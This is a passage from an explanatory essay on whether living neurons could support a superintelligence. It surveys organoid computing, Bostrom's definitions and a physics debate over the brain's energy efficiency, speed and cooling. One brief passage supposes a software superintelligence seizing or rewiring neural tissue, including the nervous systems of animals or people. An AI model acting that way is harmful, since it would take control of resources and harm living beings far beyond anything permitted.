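# Could a superintelligence be built from biological neurons? How the material of a mind affects its efficiency and capability

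## The proposal and the ideas needed to judge it

A biological superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that would run at least partly on living neurons and think far better than any human in nearly every field. The idea starts from the fact that the human brain supports general intelligence on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. Some people therefore expect living tissue to rival computer chips, while others think any advanced mind would abandon it.

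Their dispute is about the substrate, the physical material, such as neurons or silicon, that carries out a computation or gives rise to a mind. There are five separate questions about neurons as a substrate: whether they could support a superintelligence, whether they would do so efficiently, whether a designer free to use any material would choose them, whether intelligence requires them, and whether using them would wrong anyone. Answering one of these questions seldom settles another.

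### Three proposals

People who write about superintelligence and neurons often have different projects in mind. One is to use neurons as processors. Engineers would grow them from stem cells, keep them alive on top of electronics and feed them data. This project would not start with a person or a body, so any intelligence would have to come from growing more tissue and training it. Small machines of this kind are already on the market. The company Cortical Labs rents out time on living human neurons over the internet, according to *Brain farming*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

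Another project is to enlarge or link human brains through genetic engineering of embryos, implants that add connections, or cables or radio links between brains. Human brains already think, so nobody has to discover how to make tissue intelligent. It is uncertain, however, whether the changes would help and what they would do to the person.

In the remaining proposal, a superintelligence already exists as software on ordinary chips and takes over or rewires neural tissue as extra hardware. It might grow neurons in vats after losing access to chip factories, or use the nervous systems of living animals or people. It might know how to design and train neural tissue, which human engineers do not. But the neurons would not be the source of the superintelligence, and the proposal depends on whether tissue would be worth using for a machine that could run on chips instead.

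Evidence about one project can be irrelevant to another. If a brain implant proves dangerous, that is a reason not to enhance people this way, but it has no bearing on neurons grown in a dish. If neurons in a dish learn a simple game, that is a small step towards living processors, but it doesn't show whether a machine would ever have a use for them.

### What counts as a superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. The definition fits all three projects and does not depend on the material. It allows for a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue", meaning tissue from the brain's outer layer grown in a laboratory. Bostrom also left open whether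 a superintelligence would be conscious.

A dish of neurons that beat every computer at one task, using a thousandth of the energy, would still fall far short of this standard. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. By that standard, ten thousand brains joined by cable would qualify only if they worked as one mind. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) does allow for groups. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, the book recognises a "collective" superintelligence made up of smaller intellects, as well as a mind that thinks as humans do but faster and a mind that can do intellectual work humans cannot do at all.

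The phrase "biological superintelligence" can cause confusion because it has a second, broader meaning. Bouchard (2023), in *Biological superintelligence*, applies it to any superhuman mind whose functional architecture closely resembles the brain's, whether or not it contains organic matter. This includes brain emulations, which are software copies of particular brains, as well as people with implants and bioengineered "superbrains". A reader replying online would reserve the term for minds made of organic material and call an emulation "biologically descended" instead. The narrower usage suits a question about materials, since an emulation contains no living tissue and its speed and power use depend on the computer running it.

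### Neurons in brains and in dishes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end, the spike releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap and make the next cell more or less likely to fire. This junction is called a synapse. Experience changes the strength of synapses, and the brain stores much of what it learns in those strengths. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom estimates that the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, or roughly 500 trillion synapses.

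Laboratories can now make human neurons by reprogramming skin or blood cells into stem cells and turning those into neurons. The cells form a flat layer of cultured neurons when spread over a surface. Under other conditions they assemble themselves into a brain organoid, a small three-dimensional clump with some of the cell types and layering of a real brain. In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues (2023) describe organoids from their own laboratory that are less than half a millimetre across and contain fewer than 100,000 cells. Each is about one three-millionth the size of a human brain. Other groups have grown organoids of three to five millimetres and kept them alive for more than a year.

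To compute anything useful, the cells need input and output. An electrode array is a chip whose electrodes stimulate the neurons growing on it and record their spikes. A flat chip touches only the underside of a round organoid, so Smirnova and colleagues propose enclosing organoids in shells of electrodes. In a closed loop, the recorded spikes change what the neurons receive next. For example, the spikes might steer an object in a simulated game, and the neurons then receive signals indicating where it went. A biological computer combines these parts in one machine, along with life support for the cells and ordinary electronics that translate signals to and from them.

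### From Bernal to organoid intelligence

The idea is much older than the technology. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal told what he called a fable about a brain living in a cylinder, with a mechanical blood supply and with instruments in place of most of the body. He reasoned that if surgeons could join a nerve to an electrical device, they could also join it to a cell in another person's brain, by wire or by radio. Minds in permanent contact would come to function as a single "compound brain", although the connections within each member would stay denser than those between members. Members would specialise, and the compound brain would keep the memories of those who died. Later, manufactured living material would take over functions such as memory and reflexes, and the brain would spread out into separate groups of cells across a considerable space.

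A year later, Olaf Stapledon published *Last and First Men* (1930), a novel in which a future human species grows a brain twelve feet across, with an electric pump for a heart and a chemical factory for a gut. It goes mad and dies after four years because of its own weight and faults in its blood chemistry. Its makers then grow a new brain inside a concrete turret forty feet wide, with its cells spread among compartments that are supplied with blood through tubes. This one succeeds, but it takes eight years to reach the mentality of a newborn and nearly fifty to reach that of a bright adolescent. In the next chapter, ten thousand such Great Brains link up by radio and breed a race of humans whose nervous systems they control from a distance, an early version of the idea that a superior mind might use other creatures' neural tissue. Their research still stalls, and they conclude that "something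 more than mere bulk of brain" is necessary. A novel is not evidence, but Stapledon identified difficulties that any real project would meet. A large mass of tissue has to be kept supplied, it takes time to mature, and size alone does not bring insight.

Bostrom's 2014 book treated biology as a set of practical routes to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, another of the reading group's summaries, lists genetic enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and better-organised networks of people. Bostrom thought genetic methods such as iterated embryo selection, which packs many rounds of selection into a single generation, might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He thought interfaces were less promising because they carry serious health risks, eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels into the brain, and the brain probably has bottlenecks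 elsewhere. He also pointed out that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so brains have no shared format for passing thoughts to one another, which is a fundamental problem for Bernal's scheme.

Bostrom saw biology as a stage on the way to machines. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, he favoured improving human cognition first, so that more competent people would oversee the transition, but held that machines could ultimately process far more information than any enhanced cortex. The philosopher David Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), instead expects "recursively self-improving organic robots", by which he means living beings such as ourselves, to reach superintelligence by editing their own genetic code.

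Research on growing processors became an organised programme in the 2020s. Interested researchers met at a workshop in February 2022, and a year later Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues published their plan for what they called "organoid intelligence". They proposed to scale organoids up to about 10 million cells, feed them through tiny fluid channels, train them in closed loops, and eventually connect them to sensors and to one another. Reasoning from what whole brains can do, they suggested that the result could be faster, more efficient and more powerful than silicon computing. As far as they knew, nobody had yet reported using an organoid as a learning system; the nearest precedent was a flat culture of neurons in a simulated game. They also cautioned that words such as "cognition" and "intelligence" do not transfer directly to simple cell cultures.

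### Five units of efficiency

Much of that inference concerns efficiency, a word with no fixed meaning until someone attaches a unit. Five units matter here:

- energy, in joules for a given task (one watt is one joule per second);
- speed, in seconds until the result;
- space, in litres of hardware;
- data, in the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill;
- money, in dollars for building and running the system.

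A substrate can do well on one of these and badly on another. Neurons, for example, use little power but are slow. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's figure that neurons peak at about 200 spikes a second, compared with about 2 billion cycles a second for a microprocessor.

Figures from Smirnova and colleagues on the game of Go show that whether a human or a program learns more efficiently depends on whether efficiency is measured in games or in time. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion, trained on 160,000 games. A person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play that many. A strong player who reached the top after ten years at that rate would have played about 9,000 games, fewer than AlphaGo by a factor of about 17. But AlphaGo's training took four weeks, which is shorter than ten years by a factor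 of about 130.

AlphaGo and a human player are closer in energy use than the paper's general argument suggests. The paper argues that brains need less power and fewer examples, and that these two advantages multiply, so a machine spends about 10¹⁰ times more energy to learn a new task. This calculation assumes that a machine takes as long over each example as a person does, but AlphaGo was far quicker. The paper estimates that training AlphaGo used about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules, roughly what an active adult's body consumes in a decade. Our imaginary player, who studies for ten years, would therefore use about as much energy as AlphaGo, or a fifth or a sixth as much if only the brain's share counts.

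A comparison of efficiency depends as much on what it includes as on the unit it uses. Smirnova and colleagues compare the brain, which runs on 20 watts, with Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, which runs on 21 megawatts. They treat the two as about equally fast, though the brain's speed is only an estimate and they acknowledge that the two do quite different work. They list Frontier's price as $600 million and the brain's as "not applicable", but neurons in a laboratory do have a price, and they need pumps, incubators and nutrient fluid. Smirnova and colleagues also note that modern cell culture uses a lot of energy relative to the small organoids it now supports.

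### What the human brain proves, and what it leaves open

Enthusiasts and sceptics both start from the brain as a working example of general intelligence. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community*, from the organisers of the 2022 workshop, calls the brain "arguably the most powerful computation system known", and Bostrom's 2014 article cites it as the only actual example of a generally intelligent system. This example rules out any claim that neurons are too slow, noisy or fragile for general intelligence.

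It stops at the human level, though, and a superintelligence is by definition well above that. As the reader who replied to Bouchard observed, natural brains do not contain superintelligence, so someone must add to them or change them. If a computer is added, the superhuman ability may come from the silicon. Adding more neural tissue or wiring may not help. *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022), an essay on giving living brains extra connections, lists several reasons for doubt: each inserted connection could do a little local damage, which would add up over millions of them; neurons may already be working close to their collective capacity; and the brain may already make all the connections it can use.

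The proof also applies to neurons in a particular arrangement. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that a brain-like artificial network would need suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input, as well as sufficient hardware. Cultured neurons already have biological mechanisms of learning, but a dish does not supply the architecture that a brain inherits through its genes, or anything like the experience of a childhood. Growing a kilogram of neurons would therefore reproduce the material of a brain but not the conditions under which that material is known to become intelligent.

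*Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow*, an essay by a writer interested in genetic enhancement, attributes most of the disadvantages of biological brains to their reliance on molecules and ions drifting from place to place. A signal takes 0.5 to 1 millisecond to cross a synapse and moves along an axon at about 100 metres per second, millions of times slower than in a wire. The author thinks genetic engineering could raise human IQ into the low or mid 200s, but that going much further would require a major redesign of how neurons work. The IQ figure is a guess, and the author accepts that the simple model behind it must break down somewhere above the present human range.

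Readers of the essay disputed the diagnosis. One pointed out that diffusion is fast enough over the micrometre distances at which cells mostly use it, and that some synapses are electrical, with almost no delay, although they are less flexible than chemical ones. Another argued that evolution has left room for improvement even with ordinary neurons, because birds seem to pack more processing into a given volume than mammals do, and because a human baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which would not limit tissue in a vat. In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom notes that minor changes in brain volume and wiring between apes and humans had major consequences for what our species could achieve. This is good evidence that modest changes can greatly improve neural tissue. But evolution found those changes by trying variants in living animals over millions of years, and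 an engineer would have to find the next ones deliberately.

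## What physics says about energy, speed and size

How far an engineer could improve on the brain's energy efficiency depends partly on how close the brain already is to the physical limit. If it computes with about as little energy as any machine could, neurons will be hard to beat. If it uses a million times more than the minimum, its 20-watt power consumption is a weaker reason to grow processors from living cells. Writers have defended both positions using the same piece of physics, the minimum heat that a computer must release when it erases information.

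### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without regard to what it held before. Two possible states have become one. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in: S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The reset halves W, so the entropy of the cell falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

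Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reported the first measurement. Physicists used a laser to trap a tiny bead in two adjoining energy wells and tracked it as it flipped between them.

We can estimate how far the brain is from the Landauer limit using figures from *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay by Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and AI hardware. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and each handles a spike roughly once every two seconds, for a total of 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. If each event counts as one to ten arithmetic steps, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ steps a second. Cannell assumes this work uses 10 watts, half the usual figure for the whole brain. Each step then uses between 10⁻¹⁴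 and 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase between 3 million and 30 million bits at the Landauer limit.

That is a huge gap if a synaptic event amounts to setting a single bit, but a much smaller one if the event does something that would take any machine millions of bit erasures. The limit applies only to erasure, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle avoid most of the energy loss.

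### Half a million times worse, or ten

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the brain wastes most of its energy. In a 2021 passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Yudkowsky put the brain at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. His reason was that, to be ready to fire again, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane along every stretch of fibre. He later added, in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), that about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each spike across a synapse, and the cell then has to recover them. All of these movements are irreversible, and he could not see how a brain that needs so many of them could be near the limit.

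Cannell estimates that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size. He bases this on estimates of the energy such a machine would need to keep bits reliable, send signals and do arithmetic. Critics have disputed all three estimates, with varying success.

### The cost of a reliable bit

A bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or heat will flip it at random. The chance of a flip is roughly exp(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. If the barrier is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. One electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. With a barrier of 0.1 eV the chance is about 2 per cent, and with 1 eV it is less than one in 10¹⁶. Cannell therefore assigns each operation an energy of between 0.1 and 1 eV. The upper figure is about 50 times the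 Landauer limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, objects that a machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases a bit. DaemonicSigil tested the idea with a simulation in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. A particle sits in one of several states, heat makes it hop between them, and the program raises and lowers the energy of each state on a fixed schedule. Forcing the particle over a high barrier, as in one of Landauer's models, used about 20 kT. Another procedure removes the barrier before resetting the bit, since it doesn't matter if heat scrambles a bit that is about to be erased. This used 0.81 kT, close to the ideal of 0.69 kT, with a target error rate of one in 10¹⁵. It took about nine times as long as resetting a bit that had no barrier.

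Cannell replied that moving the barrier is also an operation on a bit and must use just as much energy. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way whatever the bit holds, so moving it creates no new information to erase. This answer seems right. Mike Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whose work both had cited, partly backed it in a comment on the simulation. Frank's figure of about 1 eV described conventional designs, which discard the energy of each signal. He wrote that more complicated procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but that they generally take longer and most analyses leave out the energy that drives the controls.

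The factor of 50 is therefore realistic for conventional electronics, but it is not a law of nature. Neurons cannot avoid such energy losses in the same way, because they cannot recover the energy of a spike after firing it.

### The cost of a wire

Sending signals also takes energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that use energy each time they pass a bit along. At 1 eV per tile, moving one bit a millimetre takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, or a tenth of that at lower voltages with error correction. Wires in real chips fall in this range. Cannell applies the same estimate to the brain. His figures imply about a billion metres of nerve fibre carrying some 10 bits a second, which would use about 1 watt.

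The physicist Steven Byrnes rejects this model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy. For example, all the data stored on Earth travels around the sun every year using practically none. A chip loses energy in its wires because it has to charge them, and the loss grows with the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so engineers run the wires at that voltage too, although a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise. Wires at the lower voltage would lose about 500,000 times less energy.

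To use such faint signals, a chip would need a voltage converter at every transistor or a different kind of switch, such as a microscopic mechanical contact. Byrnes thinks several of these approaches are sound in principle, and some have worked in laboratories, but he does not expect chip factories to adopt them soon. Energy lost in wires still constrains ordinary chips. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, which estimates how efficient such chips could become, counts this loss in addition to the energy used to switch transistors.

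If the tile model is wrong, its agreement with real chips needs another explanation. Byrnes gets a similar number from textbook electronics by assuming 500 millivolts on the wires, and he regards the match as a coincidence. Another reader traced the tiles to papers about the densest possible processors. In those papers, the energy per tile is the energy used to copy each switch's output to several neighbours, not to send a signal down a long wire.

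Cannell then said he regretted calling his figure "fundamental". He kept a narrower claim, that machines which discard their signal energy face a trade-off between size, speed and energy, and that evolution and chip designers have arrived at similar solutions. The thinnest axons use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, while axons with an insulating sheath use about 5 × 10⁻²¹, similar to the copper wires on a chip. This shows that neurons are competitive with today's wires, but it is weaker evidence of a limit, because Byrnes's explanation for the chips' losses does not involve biology.

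Low-voltage wires would help electronics but not neurons. An axon has to rebuild its spike along the way by letting ions through its membrane and then pumping them back, so a longer axon uses more energy. Axons also can't save much energy by being thinner, because the pores that let the ions through open at random many times a second. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, an axon much thinner than existing ones would send spikes when the neuron was not supposed to fire.

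### The cost of a multiplication

A synapse scales each incoming spike by its own strength, and the receiving neuron adds up the results. An artificial network does the equivalent when it multiplies an input by a stored number, called a weight, and adds the result to a running total.

A synapse does this in analogue form by letting through more or fewer charged particles. A random count of N particles varies by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell's calculation gives about 100,000, which matches estimates of the number of ions that enter the receiving cell at a typical synapse. At 0.1 eV per particle, each event uses 10,000 eV, which comes to between about 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Adding the watt for wiring gives a minimum of between a tenth and a fifth of the 10 watts that Cannell allows.

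Ten thousand electronvolts is about 500,000 times the Landauer limit, almost exactly Yudkowsky's factor. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows where he and Cannell disagree. Yudkowsky treats energy use of about this size as waste, while Cannell treats it as the energy needed for one fairly precise multiplication.

Yudkowsky replied on the prize thread that Cannell had not explained why the job needs thousands of redundant molecules and ions. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores its own strength and adjusts it during learning, and that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same. This is a good reply to anyone who counts a synaptic event as one bit, but it does not show that an analogue device with 100,000 particles is the most energy-efficient way to do the work.

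DaemonicSigil calculated a much lower minimum for a digital machine. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding them erases at most 16 bits, which requires about 0.3 eV, some 30,000 times less than Cannell's figure. However, an ordinary multiplier also erases many intermediate results, so only a reversible machine could get close to 0.3 eV.

The assumption of 8 bits matters a great deal because each additional bit of precision quadruples the number of particles needed. Measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, suggest an average of about 5 bits, which would need about 1,000 particles, one sixty-fourth as many. Cannell defends the higher figure by arguing that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and that the most precise synapses use most of the energy. If 5 bits is enough, though, his minimum depends almost entirely on the wiring,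 the weakest part of his model.

Another critic on the prize thread questioned whether synaptic events are the right thing to count. Simulating a box of gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Similarly, the brain may use little energy per event and still use far more events than thinking requires. Cannell regards this as a question about software. But a designer would want to know the energy per thought, and thermodynamics gives only the energy per event.

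Cannell's factor of ten is a reasonable estimate for an irreversible machine near room temperature, with analogue synapses of about 8 bits and wires like today's. He told his critics that he meant only these conventional machines, and agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". He expects reversible computers to be large, slow and extremely sensitive to noise, because they cannot erase errors at every step. DaemonicSigil thinks he dismisses the alternatives too quickly, and points out that some superconductors, which carry current without loss, already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

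Neurons cannot use any of these escapes, because they compute irreversibly, die if they freeze, and signal by moving ions. If Cannell is right, better neurons could do the same work with perhaps a tenth of the energy. Other materials could make the same saving, and a much larger one if the engineering ever succeeds.

### Speed

The gap in speed is far wider, and neither side disputes it. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so a neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second. A chip, by Cannell's figures, runs at about a billion cycles a second (1 gigahertz), which is about a million times faster. Signals in a chip travel at roughly half the speed of light, also about a million times faster than the 100 metres a second of signals in an axon.

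The ratio for thinking could be smaller, because a transistor does less in one step than a neuron does. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a deliberately generous allowance for this by supposing that matching one spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. The supplement puts the fastest neurons at a hundred spikes a second, so on these figures a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The calculation covers only how fast one step can follow another, not the memory and power that such a mind would need.

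Distance adds to the difference. In both a brain and a computer, a signal travels roughly 10 centimetres in one cycle, so each is about the right size for its speed. A ball of neurons 10 metres across would be far too large for its speed, because a signal would take a tenth of a second to cross it even on the fastest axons. An electronic signal could cover the same distance in about 70 nanoseconds.

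The brain makes up for its slow neurons by taking few steps. People can recognise what they see, and do many other mental tasks, in between a tenth of a second and a second. At about 10 milliseconds a step, they have time for only ten to a hundred steps. Cannell concludes that the fastest possible minds would also have to take few steps, and that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. One critic pointed out that this comparison excludes faster hardware by definition. The conclusion is about good design, so a machine that used the same design on faster hardware could still think faster than a biological brain.

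### The trade-off between speed, memory and heat

Cannell argues that the brain's parts evolved to be slow because of energy constraints. He imagines an electronic device with the same circuit as a brain, in which each artificial synapse uses as little energy per event as a real one. The device's power is the energy per event times the number of events per second, so running it a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the power.

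| Clock rate | Power | Heat per square metre of surface | Time for a human year of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz (brain speed) | 10 W | 1 kW | 1 year |
| 1 MHz | 10 kW | 1 MW | about 9 hours |
| 1 GHz | 10 MW | 1 GW | about 30 seconds |

The heat column uses Cannell's figure of 0.01 square metres for the brain's surface area. A one-litre sphere has about five times that area, but using the larger area makes little difference to the pattern.

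In this model, a year of thought takes about 90 kilowatt-hours in each row, regardless of speed, but a faster device has to get rid of the same heat in much less time. The bottom row is probably too optimistic for ordinary transistors. Cannell estimates that they could run at around a megahertz on the brain's very low voltages, but gigahertz speeds need a higher voltage and therefore more energy per event.

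With power fixed at 10 watts, more speed means less memory. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. A device that ran a million times faster on the same power could keep only about a millionth as much memory in use, around 125 megabytes. He argues that a large, slow memory is better for a learner, which has to store what it experiences over a lifetime. This convincingly explains why an animal that lives on food has a slow brain, but a machine connected to a power station can have both the memory and the speed if it can stay cool.

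Cannell illustrated the cooling problem by calculating how hot each device would get if it could lose heat only by radiation. At a gigahertz, the temperature would be well above that of the sun's surface. Critics on the prize thread replied that real brains and chips lose heat by contact with something cooler, such as blood or an air-cooled block of metal.

One of them, John, argued that a device might be able to shrink without getting hotter. If its width halves, its wires are half as long and give off half the heat. Its surface area falls to a quarter, so each square centimetre has to pass twice as much heat. But the heat also has half as far to go, so the same temperature difference drives twice the flow, and the device gets no hotter. Cannell objected that a given amount of coolant can absorb only a limited amount of heat, and that shorter wires don't reduce the energy used by the synapses.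 John himself was not confident of the scaling.

John's point about colder coolant was stronger. The brain is at most about 2.5 degrees warmer than the blood that cools it, while an electronic device at the same temperature as the brain could be about a hundred times that much warmer than its coolant if it used liquid nitrogen. Running a device at a tenth of the temperature also cuts the Landauer limit to a tenth, but the refrigerator uses all the energy this saves to pump the heat back out.

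Water that warms by 30 degrees as it passes through a device can remove 10 kilowatts of heat at a flow of about 5 litres a minute, which requires only modest plumbing. Removing 10 megawatts would take about 80 litres a second, far too much to force through an object the size of a brain. The device would have to be larger, so signals would take longer to cross it. At 10 metres across, each crossing would take about 70 clock cycles. Heat is therefore no great obstacle to a brain-like device that runs a thousand times faster than neurons, provided that engineers can match the energy a synapse uses per event, but a millionfold speedup is much harder.

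Cooling may also help explain the brain's size. Each synapse's share of the brain is about 5 cubic micrometres, but 100,000 molecules a nanometre across would fill only about a ten-thousandth of a cubic micrometre. Cannell estimates that, even allowing for wiring, the brain is probably 10 times wider than it needs to be, and at most 100 times. He suggests that a smaller brain would have been harder to keep cool. An electronic device with better cooling could be much smaller, whereas neurons need room for blood vessels and the machinery that keeps cells alive.

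### Keeping memory next to computation

Regardless of the disputed limits, the brain has one large energy advantage over an ordinary computer because it stores its memory where it computes. A graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, keeps the weights of a large network in memory chips a few centimetres from its arithmetic units. Cannell estimates on the prize thread that fetching one 8-bit weight from a centimetre away takes about 10⁻¹¹ joules. This is 100 times the energy a synapse uses for a complete event, and it does not include the GPU's arithmetic.

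*Brain Efficiency* estimates that reading a whole brain's weights, 10¹⁵ bits, across 3 centimetres would take about 3,000 joules. Doing so a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. In a brain the weights don't have to move, because each synapse both stores a weight and multiplies by it. Only the spikes have to travel long distances, and since each neuron has thousands of synapses, this means moving roughly 10,000 times fewer values.

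GPUs fetch weights from memory less often by using each one many times per fetch. Multiplying two N × N grids of numbers takes about 2N³ arithmetic operations but only about 3N² memory operations, so the amount of arithmetic per memory operation grows with N. Multiplying a grid by a single list involves only about one arithmetic operation per memory operation. According to Cannell, a GPU can do about a thousand arithmetic operations for every value it fetches, so it works efficiently only when it has about a thousand inputs to process together. A company with many users can supply that many inputs by running many copies of a model at once, but a single mind thinking one thought at a time cannot, because each step depends on the one before.

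The saving comes from short distances, so it is available in any material where sending a signal uses energy. One electronic version is a grid of crossed wires with a small device at each crossing that stores a weight. Inputs arrive along the rows, each device multiplies its input by its weight, and the results add up along the columns. However, every weight needs its own hardware, even if it is idle most of the time, as most synapses are. Cannell expects neuromorphic chips, which copy such features of the brain, to eventually cut the power needed for a brain-sized artificial mind to about 10 watts. He rates the brain's efficiency very highly but expects engineers to reproduce it in electronics, without living neurons.

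## What living brains cost and how far they scale

Researchers have to estimate a living brain's power consumption indirectly, though arguments from physics take it as a given. Neurons run on ATP, a molecule that cells make from glucose and oxygen and break down wherever they need energy. Measuring ATP directly in a human brain would be highly invasive, so researchers usually measure glucose instead. They inject a radioactive molecule similar to glucose, which cells absorb like ordinary glucose but cannot fully break down, and a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner shows where it builds up. Magnetic resonance imaging can track blood flow at the same time.

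The review *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's total power consumption at about 17 watts. Other estimates range from 15 to 25 watts. The brain accounts for about 2 per cent of an adult's weight and 20 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. Some published figures are much lower because they count only the energy that cells capture as ATP, not the energy lost in converting glucose.

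### Where the energy goes

Grey matter contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. White matter consists mainly of long axons in fatty sheaths, which connect distant regions. In both, neurons use energy even when they aren't firing, because they have to pump ions across their membranes to maintain the voltage that lets them fire. They also have to replace worn-out proteins and other parts.

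Estimates of how grey matter divides its energy have changed a good deal:

| Estimate | Upkeep and resting voltage | Spikes | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate for rats | 13% (resting voltage only) | 47% | 40% |
| Recent estimate, neurons firing 4 times a second | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Jamadar and colleagues | 31% | 9% | 61% |

The older estimate overstated how much energy spikes use because it extrapolated from the giant axons of squid. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, explains that ion channels in the sheathed axons of vertebrates open in a tighter sequence, so fewer ions leak across and have to be pumped back. The recent estimate comes from *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), which also estimates that the cortex's grey matter uses about 3.1 watts of ATP and white matter 1.9 watts. According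 to Jamadar and colleagues, 82 per cent of white matter's energy goes on upkeep and resting voltage. Living brain tissue therefore uses a lot of energy even when idle, and nobody can switch it off to save power.

Jamadar and colleagues found that the brain uses only about 5 per cent more energy during effortful tasks than at rest, a difference of less than a watt. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* gives the example of studying a bus timetable in an unfamiliar city.

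But this does not mean a brain could think on one watt. A resting brain is still storing memories, regulating the body and planning. Its background activity also seems to keep circuits ready to respond, so a much quieter brain would probably be slow to start a task. Neurons in a vat would have no body to regulate, which might save some energy, but researchers do not know how much of the background consumption serves the body and how much serves thought.

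### Communication and computation

We can also divide the energy budget according to what the energy achieves. In *Brain power*, Balasubramanian (2021) defines communication as moving information without changing it, as the optic nerve does. Computation transforms inputs into a different output, such as a decision about what the eye has seen.

In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated how much energy the cortex, the brain's outer layer, spends on computation and on communication. They treated each neuron as making an estimate from the signals it receives and encoding that estimate in the time between its spikes. This gave them a formula for the bits of information a neuron produces per joule. To apply it, they sorted the cortex's energy-consuming processes into computation, communication and other uses. By their count, computation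 uses 0.2 watts of ATP, and long-distance communication uses more than 20 times as much.

A later version of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, lowered computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35. As an internal check, the theory predicts in two ways how many synaptic events it takes to make a neuron fire, and the answers, 2,500 and 2,000, are reasonably close. The ratio is less secure, since it rose from about 20 to 35 between versions and depends on which energy uses are classed as communication. For instance, a synapse delivers a message when it releases its chemicals, so energy that the table above lists under synapses can count as communication.

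The same analysis found that a neuron's computation is about 10⁸ times less efficient than the physical ideal. This gap is larger than Yudkowsky's half a million because the analysis counts only the few bits in the neuron's output, not the thousands of synaptic events that produced them. It also found that most of the cortex's energy goes to moving signals around, which is the important result for someone hoping to build a larger brain.

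### Energy per neuron

Biologists used to assume that larger brains had larger neurons, each of which needed more energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, tested this in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. She calculated glucose use per neuron by multiplying published rates of glucose use per gram by the weight of each brain, then dividing by its number of neurons. She had counted the neurons by dissolving brains in detergent, which leaves a liquid full of cell nuclei, then taking samples of the liquid and counting the nuclei that carried a marker found in neurons.

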